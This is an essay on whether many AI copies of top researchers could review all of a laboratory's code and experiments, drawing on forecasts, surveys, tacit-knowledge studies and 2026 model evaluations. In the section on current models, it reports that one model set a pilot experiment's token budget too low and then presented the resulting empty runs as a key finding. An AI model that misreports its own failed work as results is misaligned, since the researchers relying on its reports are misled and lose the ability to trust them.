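# Copying a top researcher's judgement: what many AI copies would change in code review and experiment checking

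## The claim that copied experts could check everything

According to several forecasts of AI-driven research, once an AI model can do the work of the best human researchers, a company can run thousands or millions of copies of it. Those copies could then give every piece of code and every experiment the attention that a top researcher now gives to very few. A copy is one running instance of a model. Copies of the same model share all their weights (the numbers set during training) and differ only in the material they receive and in random variation. The claim matters for how fast AI will improve because the companies that build such models would use the copies to build the next ones.

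The claim addresses a shortage of judgement, meaning the ability to decide well, without a rule, which experiment to run, which result to distrust and which part of the code to look at. A large AI laboratory has only a few researchers whose judgement everyone wants, and their time is limited, so they read only a small part of the code and see only a small part of the experiments. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives an example in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, an essay in his *Situational Awareness* (2024). An intern at a leading laboratory spent months suggesting experiments, and the intern's supervisor, a senior researcher, kept replying that there was no need because the result was predictable. The supervisor had learned which ideas would work from years of trying things out on models. Without that supervisor, the intern would presumably have run the experiments.

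Meanwhile, the amount of work to check is growing. By mid-August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks of many steps) for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, regardless of how much the agent gets done. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI adds that its computing power had also grown. People still judge which ideas and results to pursue, and each person now has more results to judge.

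### What there is to check

An AI experiment consists of code, data, a training run and a measured result. Suppose a researcher thinks that a new way of filtering web pages would yield better training text. The researcher writes the filter, applies it to a collection of pages and starts a training run, in which a program adjusts a model's weights to improve its prediction of the next word. The usual measure for this kind of training is the loss on a held-out corpus, which is the model's average error in predicting text that the researcher kept out of the training data. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) calls this loss "the basis of pre-training progress", pre-training being the first stage of building a model. If the loss is lower than in an otherwise identical run with the old filter, the laboratory has a reason to switch to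 the new one.

Such runs use up experiment compute, the processor time available for research experiments rather than for running AI researchers or serving customers. Aschenbrenner treats experiment compute and research effort as separate inputs to progress, and grants that millions of automated researchers would have no more experiment compute than human researchers do. Extra copies can write and read more code, but they cannot recover the processor time used by a botched run.

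A team changes its shared code through pull requests, which are proposed changes submitted for review. In a code review, someone other than the author reads the change and approves it, asks for corrections or rejects it. Once the team merges the change, everybody's later experiments run on it, including any faults. AI tools have also given reviewers more to read from each day's work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, studied the pull requests that OpenAI merged into the code of Codex, its coding agent. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that three AI models estimated would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI.

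Some bugs crash the program. A crash costs the time until somebody notices, and it usually leaves an error message that points near the fault. A silent bug is worse: it lets a program or experiment finish normally while making its result wrong. Test data that leaks into training data is a simple case, and some illustrative numbers show how it works. Say the held-out corpus has 1,000 documents, and the model's loss on text it has never seen is 3.0. The new filter happens to let in a website that also supplied 50 of the held-out documents. The model memorises those 50 during training and scores a loss of 1.0 on them. The average is now

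(950 × 3.0 + 50 × 1.0) / 1,000 = 2.9.

The run finishes and the charts look normal. The filter appears to have improved the loss by 0.1, but the model is no better at new text than before. The team adopts the filter and then compares every later filter with a loss that is too low, so the damage includes the run and every decision based on it.

A simple program can search for exact duplicates, but it will miss copies that have been translated or lightly edited, and someone has to think of running it. A reviewer with good judgement might notice that a gain of 0.1 is large for a filter and look for the reason. If the claim is right, copied experts could give every experiment that kind of scrutiny.

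Aschenbrenner counts the correction of a hidden error among the decade's biggest breakthroughs in machine learning. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws, formulas that predict how the loss falls as model size, data and computing power grow. A DeepMind study known as Chinchilla revised them in 2022, and Aschenbrenner sums up the revision as "fix an implementation bug". "Bug" is a loose word for a set of choices about how to run and analyse the experiments. The error was still hidden, since the original runs finished normally, and it mattered because the formulas led laboratories to train models that were too large for the amount of text they used.

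### Where the claim comes from

Carl Shulman, a researcher who was then advising the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave an early version of this claim in a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. Shulman argued that AI starts to speed up its own development well before it reaches human-level ability, once it raises researchers' productivity by 50 or 100%. When an AI can do some part of research, it can do that part "in extreme profusion", because its labour is so cheap. Thousands of weak models might together equal one human worker, for instance by answering the same question many times and taking a majority vote. A fully human-level AI would work all 168 hours of the week, and Shulman expects it to be more focused than all but the most motivated people. Shulman did not single out code review, but the argument fits it well, since a laboratory that pays for scarce human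 hours will tend to use few of them for rereading.

A year later, Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness estimated how many AI researchers could run at once. It assumes tens of millions of processors in 2027, at about a dollar an hour each, and a 2024 price of a dollar for 33,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. That gives roughly a trillion tokens an hour. At 100 tokens a minute, a guess at the speed of an inner monologue, a person thinks 6,000 tokens an hour. The processors could therefore run the equivalent of some 200 million researchers, or 100 million if half the processors are used for experiments. Aschenbrenner offers the total only to show that very large numbers are plausible.

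The copies would be "100 million automated Alec Radfords", named after a researcher behind many of OpenAI's most important advances. The company would onboard one and then copy it. The copies could spend decades' worth of human work checking and rechecking every line of code, and a thousand of them could each do a month's work on a single experiment before it was launched. That is about 83 years of checking for one experiment, and 100 million copies could do the same for 100,000 experiments at a time.

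When Aschenbrenner asked colleagues at AI laboratories how much such care would help, they agreed that most projects could cut their compute by a factor of 3 to 10 if they avoided frivolous bugs, got things right on the first try and ran only the most informative experiments. This figure is rough because it comes from informal conversations. It also combines the savings from avoiding bugs with those from choosing better experiments, so checking might account for most of the saving or very little of it.

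Patel's version comes closest to everyday code review. The 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, which Patel developed with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes a Google with a million AI software engineers. They are as good as Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two of Google's most celebrated engineers, "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact". Training such an engineer may be expensive, but the company spreads the cost over thousands of copies, and each extra copy costs pennies. Patel then extends the idea to management. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees. Copies of an "AI Sundar" could replace all 30,000 middle managers and "review every pull request", with no conflict of interest between employee and firm.

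Patel states 25% confidence in this. That figure covers the essay's whole picture of automated firms, including AIs that merge what they have learned and companies that evolve by replication, not just the review of pull requests. Patel also says the essay is not about emulating existing humans. "Jeff Dean" is shorthand for a level of skill.

Patel has since come to expect the necessary AI much sooner. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, puts AIs as good as the best human AI researchers a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. Erdil, who worked on the earlier essay, expects a longer wait. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Neither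 forecast shows how much the copies would improve a laboratory's code and experiments.

AI agents already did some checking in 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents succeeded without human help between August and mid-October. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and at 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote in OpenAI's September figures. Agents may be poor at planning, or researchers may prefer to do it themselves.

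### Five premises

The claim in its full form depends on five premises:

1. Top research judgement is scarce, and worth much more than average judgement.
2. An AI can hold that judgement, including its tacit part: the know-how that a person uses but has not written down and may be unable to state.
3. Copies will apply it diligently to dull checking.
4. Many copies catch more bugs than one, at an acceptable price.
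5. Fewer bugs make research faster or more reliable.

Shulman's version could hold even if the copies lack the tacit knowledge, because many mediocre reviewers may still be better than no review. Aschenbrenner and Patel promise more: the best person's judgement applied to everything. In all three versions, adding copies helps only if they notice different things. If every copy overlooks the same leaked website, extra reviewers won't catch it. Research could also become sounder without becoming much faster, and forecasters have mostly cared about speed, as in the interviews based on a scenario with 30 copies of each employee.

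The sections that follow take premises 2 to 5 in order. The evidence for premise 1 is brief and mostly anecdotal. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the research non-profit Forethought suggests that there might be only "double digits" of top human researchers behind the biggest innovations. The article also mentions reports that Meta offered signing bonuses of $100 million to hire key researchers from rivals. Aschenbrenner cites the AI researcher Jason Wei, who says that people who can set the dozens of details of a large experiment by intuition and get it right the first time are "surely 10-100x AI researchers". These are insiders' impressions, and the size of a bonus also depends on how badly a company wants to deprive its competitors of the researcher.

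However, Patel later argued that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which current models excel, where persistence and a broad knowledge of neighbouring fields uncover many easy results. If so, working through many modest ideas would be productive, and a laboratory would gain less from copying its best researcher instead of a merely good one.

This evidence also falls short of the premise because almost all of it concerns research taste, the part of judgement that picks promising questions and experiments, and finding faults may require a different skill. The supervisor who could predict an intern's results might be no better than a patient junior researcher at noticing that 50 documents appear in two places. If so, the scarcity of top researchers matters much less for checking experiments than for choosing them, and a laboratory could use models much less capable than its best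 researchers for most of its checking.

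## What would count as a copy of a top researcher

"A copy of a top researcher" can mean three different things:

- Replication: a company runs many instances of one model, which may be good or bad at research.
- Parity: a model does research as well as the best researchers, without resembling any of them.
- Imitation: a model reproduces one particular person's judgement, so that it makes the choices that person would make.

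Replication is routine, since any company that serves a chatbot to many customers at once already does it. The forecasts depend on AI first reaching parity with a top researcher and then being replicated. They don't depend on AI imitating a particular researcher, although names such as Alec Radford and Jeff Dean suggest that they do.

Some forecasters describe a top researcher's ability without naming anyone. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to question eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. One question asked how likely it was that progress would become more than three times as fast if AI reached "parity with top human researchers" on various AI research tasks by 2027. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario,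 similarly defines a "superhuman AI researcher" as one that does the job of the best human AI researcher 30 times as fast, with the company able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers. On average, it must also do the jobs of other top researchers with complementary skills at the same speed and scale. Probably no single person has all those skills, so even a perfect imitation of Radford would not meet this definition.

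The number of copies in a forecast can differ from the number of researchers they amount to, because an agent in this definition can consist of several copies. These might, for instance, attempt the same task in parallel and keep the best result. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a leading company in 2027 could run 200,000 copies, which they count as 50,000 agents working at 30 times the speed of the best humans.

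Parity and imitation also call for different tests. To test imitation, one would give the person and the model the same decisions and count how often they agree, so the person's mistakes would count as correct answers. To test parity, one would compare both with what happened. Aschenbrenner's supervisor, who kept telling an intern that the results of proposed experiments were predictable, illustrates the difference. A model could learn to dismiss the same proposals in the same tone and still be unable to predict the result of a new experiment. Another model might predict results better than the supervisor, using reasoning the supervisor would not recognise. A laboratory can measure this skill on its many finished experiments, and Kokotajlo and Lifland list "predict the results of this experiment before it runs" among the tasks that might train it.

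A model could still reach parity through imitation if it were trained on records of what a company's best people decided. Whether this works depends on how much of their reasoning the records contain, which the next section discusses.

### Hard cases

Kokotajlo and Lifland call a model a superhuman coder if it writes and debugs research code as well as the best engineer in the company, even if it is mediocre at choosing what to investigate. They divide research into implementation, which means coding, running and monitoring experiments, and selection, which means thinking of experiments, ranking them and working out what the results imply. They expect AI to master implementation first because code is easier to grade than ideas. In their central forecast, the first superhuman coder has the research taste of someone at the 25th percentile of the company's researchers, and human scientists direct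 large teams of agents. They give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. If it isn't, they think human researchers working without AI help would need about four years to close the gap.

The taste that the superhuman coder lacks makes a large difference in this forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect algorithms to improve 5 times as fast with the superhuman coder as with humans alone, and 25 times as fast with the superhuman researcher.

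The coder may be close enough to a top researcher for finding bugs. Kokotajlo and Lifland have it test experiments for bugs before launch and watch them as they run. But they count interpreting results as selection, and some bugs, such as the leaked website, can be noticed only at that stage, by a reviewer who knows roughly how much filters usually help.

Another hard case is two copies that have spent a month on different projects. They are still copies as long as they share their weights, but they no longer behave alike, because each works from its own notes, logs and failed attempts. If the company then trains each one on its own month of work, their weights diverge and they become two models.

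If a company wants a thousand copies of a top researcher to check one experiment, and wants them all to know the project, it has to copy the context (the text, code and records that a copy works from) along with the model. Aschenbrenner's plan to onboard one automated researcher and then copy it does this. All thousand copies would know why the team chose its test data, but they would also share any mistaken beliefs the original had formed during the month. Fresh copies would have neither those beliefs nor the knowledge of the project.

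A company could also copy its whole research staff instead of its best member. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) measures full automation this way, as AI that can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. That multiplies research labour by 900 (30 × 30) but leaves the proportion of mediocre researchers unchanged. Taken literally, this measure would require an imitation of every employee, but Forethought uses it only to specify an amount of labour. A copied team could check far more work than the human one even if premise 1 were false, because the gain comes entirely from numbers and speed. Forethought considers AI 2027's superhuman researcher more capable than this, because it expects the best human researcher to be "worth much more than 30 average human researchers".

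### How much more the best are worth

The best-known number behind premise 1 comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland, who surveyed eight friends between November 2024 and March 2025. The friends worked, or had worked, as researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's paraphrase, they asked how much faster research would go if everyone in the company "was as good as the best" rather than as good as the company's median. The median answer was 6.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before they saw the answers. For research taste alone, the median answer was 3.25.

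This is weak evidence. Kokotajlo and Lifland publish neither the exact wording nor the eight answers, so readers can't tell whether the respondents roughly agreed or gave answers as far apart as 2 and 50. The respondents were friends of two people who forecast very fast AI progress, and some may share that outlook. They were also guessing about a company that nobody has observed. The colleagues they had seen had unequal chances, since a laboratory tends to give its best-regarded researchers the most promising projects and the most compute. Some of what looks like better judgement may come from that. Still, the survey suggests that people inside these companies think the gap is large.

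A real company would also gain less than a factor of 6.25, because its staff are not all at the median to begin with. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the present mix of people already captures half the gain on a multiplicative scale. This makes a company with its present staff 2.5 times (the square root of 6.25) as fast as an all-median one, and an all-best company 2.5 times as fast as the present one. Their 90% interval for this second factor is 1.25 to 5. They guess that 30 times as much parallel labour would speed progress up by a factor of 3, so on their numbers raising everyone to the top level is worth nearly as much.

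These estimates are for people as good as the best researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that copies of the best would be worth less, because any individual has blind spots that colleagues lack. They "wildly guess" that the lost variety multiplies research speed by somewhere between 0.28 and 0.95. At the favourable end, a company of copies would be 2.5 × 0.95, or about 2.4 times, as fast as its present staff. At the other end, the product is 0.7, so research would be slower than with the present mixed staff if the copies worked at the same speed and in the same numbers. Later in the same document, Kokotajlo and Lifland lose track of this difference and wrongly describe their survey as comparing copies of the median researchers with copies of the best.

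Davidson gives the sixfold figure more weight than it can easily bear. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson replies to sceptics who think that a shortage of experiment compute will hold automated researchers back. The sceptics borrow a formula from economics, in which the pace of progress is

Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here L is research labour and K is compute, both set to 1 at the start, and ρ measures how easily labour can stand in for compute. If ρ is negative, even unlimited labour cannot push the pace above 2^(−1/ρ). A study of American manufacturing implies a ρ of about −0.4, so the limit is 2^2.5, or 5.7. According to the survey, a company of median researchers would become 6.25 times as fast if they were all as good as the best, which is more than the formula allows for an infinite number of median researchers. Either the eight respondents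 guessed too high or manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research.

Davidson faults the comparison with manufacturing because such estimates measure the effect of adding more workers and leave out the effect of smarter ones. That seems right about taste. Picking better experiments and catching bugs before a run starts both let researchers learn more from each hour of processor time, which has much the same effect as extra compute. But estimates of the size of that effect still depend on eight guesses.

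Davidson's estimate of "double digits" of top researchers, which Transformer reported, can also support an objection to premise 1. If a few dozen people supply most of the value, the laboratories that employ them already have much of what top judgement can give. Once one person thinks of a better training method, the whole laboratory can use it. More people of the same calibre would find further ideas, though they would sometimes find the same ones.

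The gain from copying the best researchers depends on how much they have already sped up the company. In an illustrative case, a company of only median researchers moves at a pace of 1, and a company of only the best moves at 6.25. If the existing stars have lifted the real company to 2.5, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assume, raising everyone else to their level speeds it up by another factor of 2.5. If the stars have already lifted it to 5, the gain is a factor of only 1.25.

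The objection is weaker for checking than for ideas, because a careful reading of one experiment does little for the next, whereas a good idea spreads through the company. Top researchers can't read everything, and according to Kokotajlo and Lifland, even medium-sized experiments at leading companies commonly run overnight with no one watching. So a company might already get much of the possible benefit from its best people's ideas but very little from their scrutiny. The benefit of more scrutiny could still be small, and it may not require a top researcher, since even a moderately competent observer is much better than none when an experiment fails overnight.

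The survey gives only a loose upper bound on what better checking is worth. Dividing the overall median of 6.25 by the median of 3.25 for taste leaves about 1.9 for everything else the best people do better, such as writing fast code, avoiding bugs and catching other people's. This division is crude because the two medians may come from different respondents, but it suggests that respondents saw more value in choosing the right experiments than in carrying them out well.

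### How close current models are

In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work. Staff graded the output by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

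The employee standard is lower than the one the forecasts need, so a model that misses it on research tasks is presumably some way short of the best AI researchers. The 17-point gap is more useful than either score for choosing a reviewer, because a laboratory that relied on benchmarks would have thought the two models equally good. Preferring its own work is also a bad trait in a reviewer, particularly when the same model wrote the code.

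Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report an earlier round of the same project in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They define a score as the share of rubric items that the output meets, and explain that only 100% would justify handing the task over. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. If a person had submitted the work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

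In that round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget, the amount of text each could produce, too low. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer, and GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. To catch this silent bug, someone only had to find it odd that capable models so often returned nothing and look at a few of the empty runs, without any clever reading of the code.

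These shortcomings may not last. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If the October and November scores are comparable, the leading Claude model gained 17 points in about three weeks.

Epoch has also tested whether recent models could invent a training technique as good as one from a human paper the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models' best attempts reached 15% of its gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of processor time. The comparison is demanding because the human technique is a single published success, and most human ideas don't get that far either. It is still relevant, because the forecasts are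 about copies of researchers who have such successes.

Models have done much better where the target was easy to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026) set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it in a run of about 30 minutes on one processor, and kept trying to raise its scores on public safety benchmarks. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and the best AI methods beat theirs. Starting the agents from the humans' ideas did not improve the results.

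The eight-hour limit probably hurt the humans, who are used to working on a problem for longer. But the result suggests that persistence can replace a good deal of taste when an attempt takes half an hour and the score is reliable. When each attempt ties up thousands of processors, persistence takes more compute, and the supervisor saves the most by saying "no need, the result is predictable".

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI research newsletter Interconnects, expected roughly this pattern in *State of play of AI progress*. He argued that AI systems were heading towards rapid trial and error on narrow signals such as loss or benchmark scores, whereas much research depends on "poking around the data" and on hunches about which large run to launch. For example, the team behind the language-model project Tülu 3 found that a small set of synthetic instruction-following data also made the model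 better at mathematics and reasoning. Lambert calls this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by improving a score step by step. Agents that measured every side effect of every dataset might make such finds more often than people do, because they would look in more places. But they would have to recognise which finds were important, and the models did badly at picking out key findings in Epoch's test.

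A much larger experiment found a similar split between rigour and originality. Over twelve weeks, 35 laboratories let 936 AI agents post papers to a common server, talk in chat rooms and review one another's work. The agents produced 936 studies. People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) concludes that the results support a common view among researchers that agents are good at finding mistakes but poor at finding new insights. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026), the research was rigorous, but the agents still needed human guidance.

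The agents also corrected themselves. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly withdrew or amended their own claims before publication, 32 times in total and often within hours. This seems to conflict with Epoch's test, in which models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output. The type of work may explain the difference. Most of the 936 agents' experiments used fairly small language models, so another agent could check a result by running the code. Maier calls the agents reliable checkers only when they do run it. A reviewer of a training run that took six weeks and most of a laboratory's processors has to judge the result without repeating it.

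## What a copy knows that was never written down

A reviewer who cannot repeat a six-week training run has to judge it partly from experience, and people write down little of their experience. Take a reviewer who remembers that a certain data loader (the program that feeds training examples to a model) once shuffled the labels. In an illustrative case, a company trains a model to sort images into ten equally common categories. An old version of the loader mixed up the labels in one file out of every ten, so a tenth of the images got their labels at random. One in ten of those random labels is right by luck, which leaves 91% of all labels correct. Unless the model memorises individual images, the best it can do is to give the true category a probability of 0.91 and each of the other nine 0.01. Its average training loss then cannot fall below

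−(0.91 × ln 0.91 + 0.09 × ln 0.01) ≈ 0.50.

With correct labels and clear images, the loss could approach zero. A newcomer who saw it flatten at 0.5 might conclude that the images were hard to tell apart, but a reviewer who once lost a week to this bug would ask which version of the loader the run used.

The fact about the loader would fit in one sentence, but nobody wrote it down. The reviewer's sense that the curve flattened too early is harder to write down because "too early" depends on the data, the model and the settings, and the reviewer may not know which of these prompted the suspicion. People call both tacit knowledge, but an AI would have to learn them in different ways.

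### What people cannot put into words

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist keeps their balance without being able to explain how, and may even believe a wrong explanation. Polanyi explained this by how we direct our attention. When we recognise a face, we rely on many small features while attending to the whole, so we cannot list the features afterwards. Similarly, medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the list is useless to them for diagnosis until they have practised at the bedside.

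Polanyi also cites an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. The subjects came to expect a shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked which syllables preceded a shock.

On this account, an experienced checker would often see that a loss curve "looks wrong" before being able to say why. A company that interviewed its best reviewers and turned their answers into a checklist would therefore miss some of the cues they use. Polanyi accepted that later study can identify some parts of a skill, but thought such analyses are always incomplete.

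In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later at the North American laboratories they had learned from. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried. Those who succeeded did so after visits, telephone calls or staff transfers, often with more failures in between. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work and gave up.

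Collins gave an example decades later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. That made the wire to the top electrode too long, and its inductance stopped the laser from working. People who had visited a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

Written instructions could also lead a laboratory to aim for more precision than it needed. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, got the impression that they needed very precise machining, and found this impossibly difficult. Two others built working lasers with cruder electrodes. One shaped them roughly with a file, and the other, an American laboratory, used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

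Secrecy was part of the trouble. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contained enough to prove that a laboratory had done the work, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. A company has no such reason to hide things from its own AI. But even open laboratories could not tell visitors everything, because they did not yet understand which details mattered.

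Physicists at Moscow State University reported that sapphire crystals could vibrate for a very long time, a result Western groups failed to reproduce for about 20 years. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes how a Glasgow group managed it in 1999, after working alongside a Russian colleague. The Glasgow physicists said that they had mostly learned patience. They used to accept a value if several runs in a morning agreed on it, but their Russian colleague would make tiny adjustments for days before believing such a result. Like him, someone checking experiments needs to know when to distrust a number that keeps coming out the same.

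Collins sorts the knowledge that passes through personal contact into five kinds, and most of them have a counterpart in the loader example:

- Concealed knowledge: someone keeps a trick secret, or a journal has no room for it.
- Mismatched salience: the expert doesn't realise that the newcomer needs to hear about the old loader, and the newcomer doesn't know to ask.
- Ostensive knowledge: the expert can point to a curve that flattened too early but cannot describe it well enough in words.
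- Unrecognised knowledge: the expert always opens a few images before a run, out of habit, and neither person realises that this catches bugs.
- Uncognizable knowledge: people have the ability without knowing how they do it, as with speaking their native language grammatically.

### Where an AI could keep it

Some of this knowledge could be in an AI's weights. Given enough examples, a neural network can learn Polanyi's kind of knowledge without anybody stating a rule. To learn when a curve looks wrong, a model would need many curves, each labelled with what turned out to be wrong. A large laboratory has the curves, but it can label them only with the bugs that somebody found, so a run with an undiscovered bug would go into the training data as healthy.

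Training is less likely to teach a model the history of one data loader. Forethought points out in an essay on data bottlenecks that today's models mastered the Transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of tutorials, discussions and pieces of code that used it, rather than from the original paper. A few write-ups of a new idea would not teach it as well. A model may learn even less from a single incident report from one company, though it will have seen plenty of general advice about wrong labels.

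The warning about the loader is better kept in the copy's context. One sentence in the project's records is enough if the copy reads it at the right moment. When a pull request calls the old loader by name, a simple search will find the warning. But if someone has pasted the faulty lines into a new file under a different name, the copy has to notice that they resemble the old loader before it knows what to search for.

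The knowledge may also be out of an AI's reach. Suppose the engineer who found the bug fixed it in ten minutes, described the change as "fix loader" and told a colleague about it over lunch. The company could run a million copies of its best model, and none would have access to what the engineer said. The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect powerful AI to turn more of this local knowledge into records. This could happen because an AI agent that fixes a loader leaves a transcript of what it tried, not just a two-word description. But these transcripts won't cover work done before the company began using agents.

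A copy can sometimes catch a bug without the reviewer's memory of having seen it before. If it compares 50 random images from the illustrative dataset with their labels, it has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.91^50) of finding at least one wrong label. A busy person needs a reason to spend an hour on this, but copies could do it before every run. The reviewer's memory is more useful for bugs that have no such quick test.

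### How people and copies learn

A researcher needs years of runs and mistakes to learn to judge curves, but a single bad week can be enough to teach them about the loader. Models need far more material. Forethought estimates that today's language models train on five to six orders of magnitude more text than a person processes in a lifetime. A company can partly meet this need by training models on the recorded work of many people and agents. But those records contain plenty of code and much less that demonstrates good research judgement. Forethought suggests that laboratories may have to record their researchers' screens.

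Copies have their clearest advantage in transfer. The Glasgow physicists needed several visits over a year to learn one technique, whereas a company can duplicate a model's weights and notes exactly. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel also expects a central AI to absorb everything its copies have learned, including all their tacit knowledge. This takes more than duplication, because if one copy has learned about the loader and another about a faulty evaluation script, somebody has to get both lessons into one model. Patel suggests written summaries, exchanges of the models' internal representations, or direct edits to the weights. Summaries have the same problem that Collins's physicists had with papers. Exchanging internal representations might avoid it, but a footnote in the essay suggests that companies may want copies to keep communicating in discrete tokens, not necessarily those of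 a human language, because having to compress a thought can turn information into insight.

People learn from their work every day without trying to, but a copy's weights normally stay fixed while it works. What it learns about the loader exists only in that session's context, and unless it saves a note or the company trains on the session, the next copy starts without it. According to Forethought, models already learn much more efficiently from material in their context than from training, but less flexibly than people do and over shorter periods. Forethought expects that lasting improvement will require future models to build up internal representations on the job, instead of only lists of words.

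Finally, knowledge goes out of date as research moves on. If the company replaces its data pipeline, a reviewer who still asks about the old loader wastes everyone's time. Copies sharing an outdated note would do the same on every pull request at once. The note is easier to correct, though, because deleting a line from a shared file is quicker than changing the habits of several hundred people. Outdated intuitions in the weights are harder to find and remove than a note.

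### Whether copies can keep up with the frontier

The AI researcher Oliver Sourbut doubts that a company can capture judgement once and then copy it indefinitely. Sourbut treats research taste as a kind of capital. People build it up through contact with frontier experiments, and it loses value as the frontier moves, which happens very quickly in a field like AI. Laboratory notes and interviews can give a model a start, but someone who reads about an experiment learns less than someone who ran it. The copies still need new experiments to stay current, however fast they think.

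Tom Davidson replied to Sourbut that copies would have more of this experience than any person. If it takes 1,000 experiments to move the field forward one step, a human expert might see 10 of them closely, while an AI that learns from all its copies would see all 1,000. Davidson expects AIs to gather more frontier experience in under a year than an expert gets in a lifetime. Sourbut answered that people also learn from their colleagues' experiments, with some loss that is probably small inside a single laboratory. By the end, Sourbut thought they had roughly the same model of the problem but used somewhat different numbers.

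How much a copy learns from each experiment matters most. On Davidson's figures, the AI sees 100 times as many experiments as the expert, so it learns more only if it needs fewer than 100 times as many to learn the same lesson. Models train on at least 100,000 times as much text as a person takes in. That makes a 100-fold advantage look less secure, though it doesn't measure how well models learn from experiments, since they also learn far more facts from all that text than any person does. Learning from context could narrow the gap considerably.

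Davidson also has to assume that the records of those 1,000 experiments contain what mattered. If someone noticed something odd about a curve but never wrote it down, all the copies will read the same incomplete log. This assumption becomes safer as agents run more of the experiments themselves. Sourbut has to assume that frontier taste changes faster than copies can relearn it, and that general skill at designing experiments does little to compensate.

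In a later essay, Forethought accepts much of this argument. It expects early AI researchers to rely heavily on what humans have written about existing methods. When these AIs invent something new, there will be no tutorials about it, and they could again become worse than human researchers. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". The AIs could make up for the missing material by generating many worked examples of the new technique, or by developing ways to learn from fewer examples. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion, but it bases this on argument and rough reasoning, not measurements of how quickly models master a new technique.

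A checker is less exposed to this than someone choosing research directions. Knowledge of common bugs lasts, because wrong labels, for example, harm almost any model that learns from them, whatever its design. But knowledge of what a healthy run looks like goes out of date with each new method. Even the best human reviewer then has to relearn what counts as a suspicious loss, at the time when the company has the fewest old runs to compare with.

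### What project context has done for AI reviewers

In tests in 2025 and 2026, giving AI reviewers more project knowledge helped a little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse. The loader example suggests it should help more than that.

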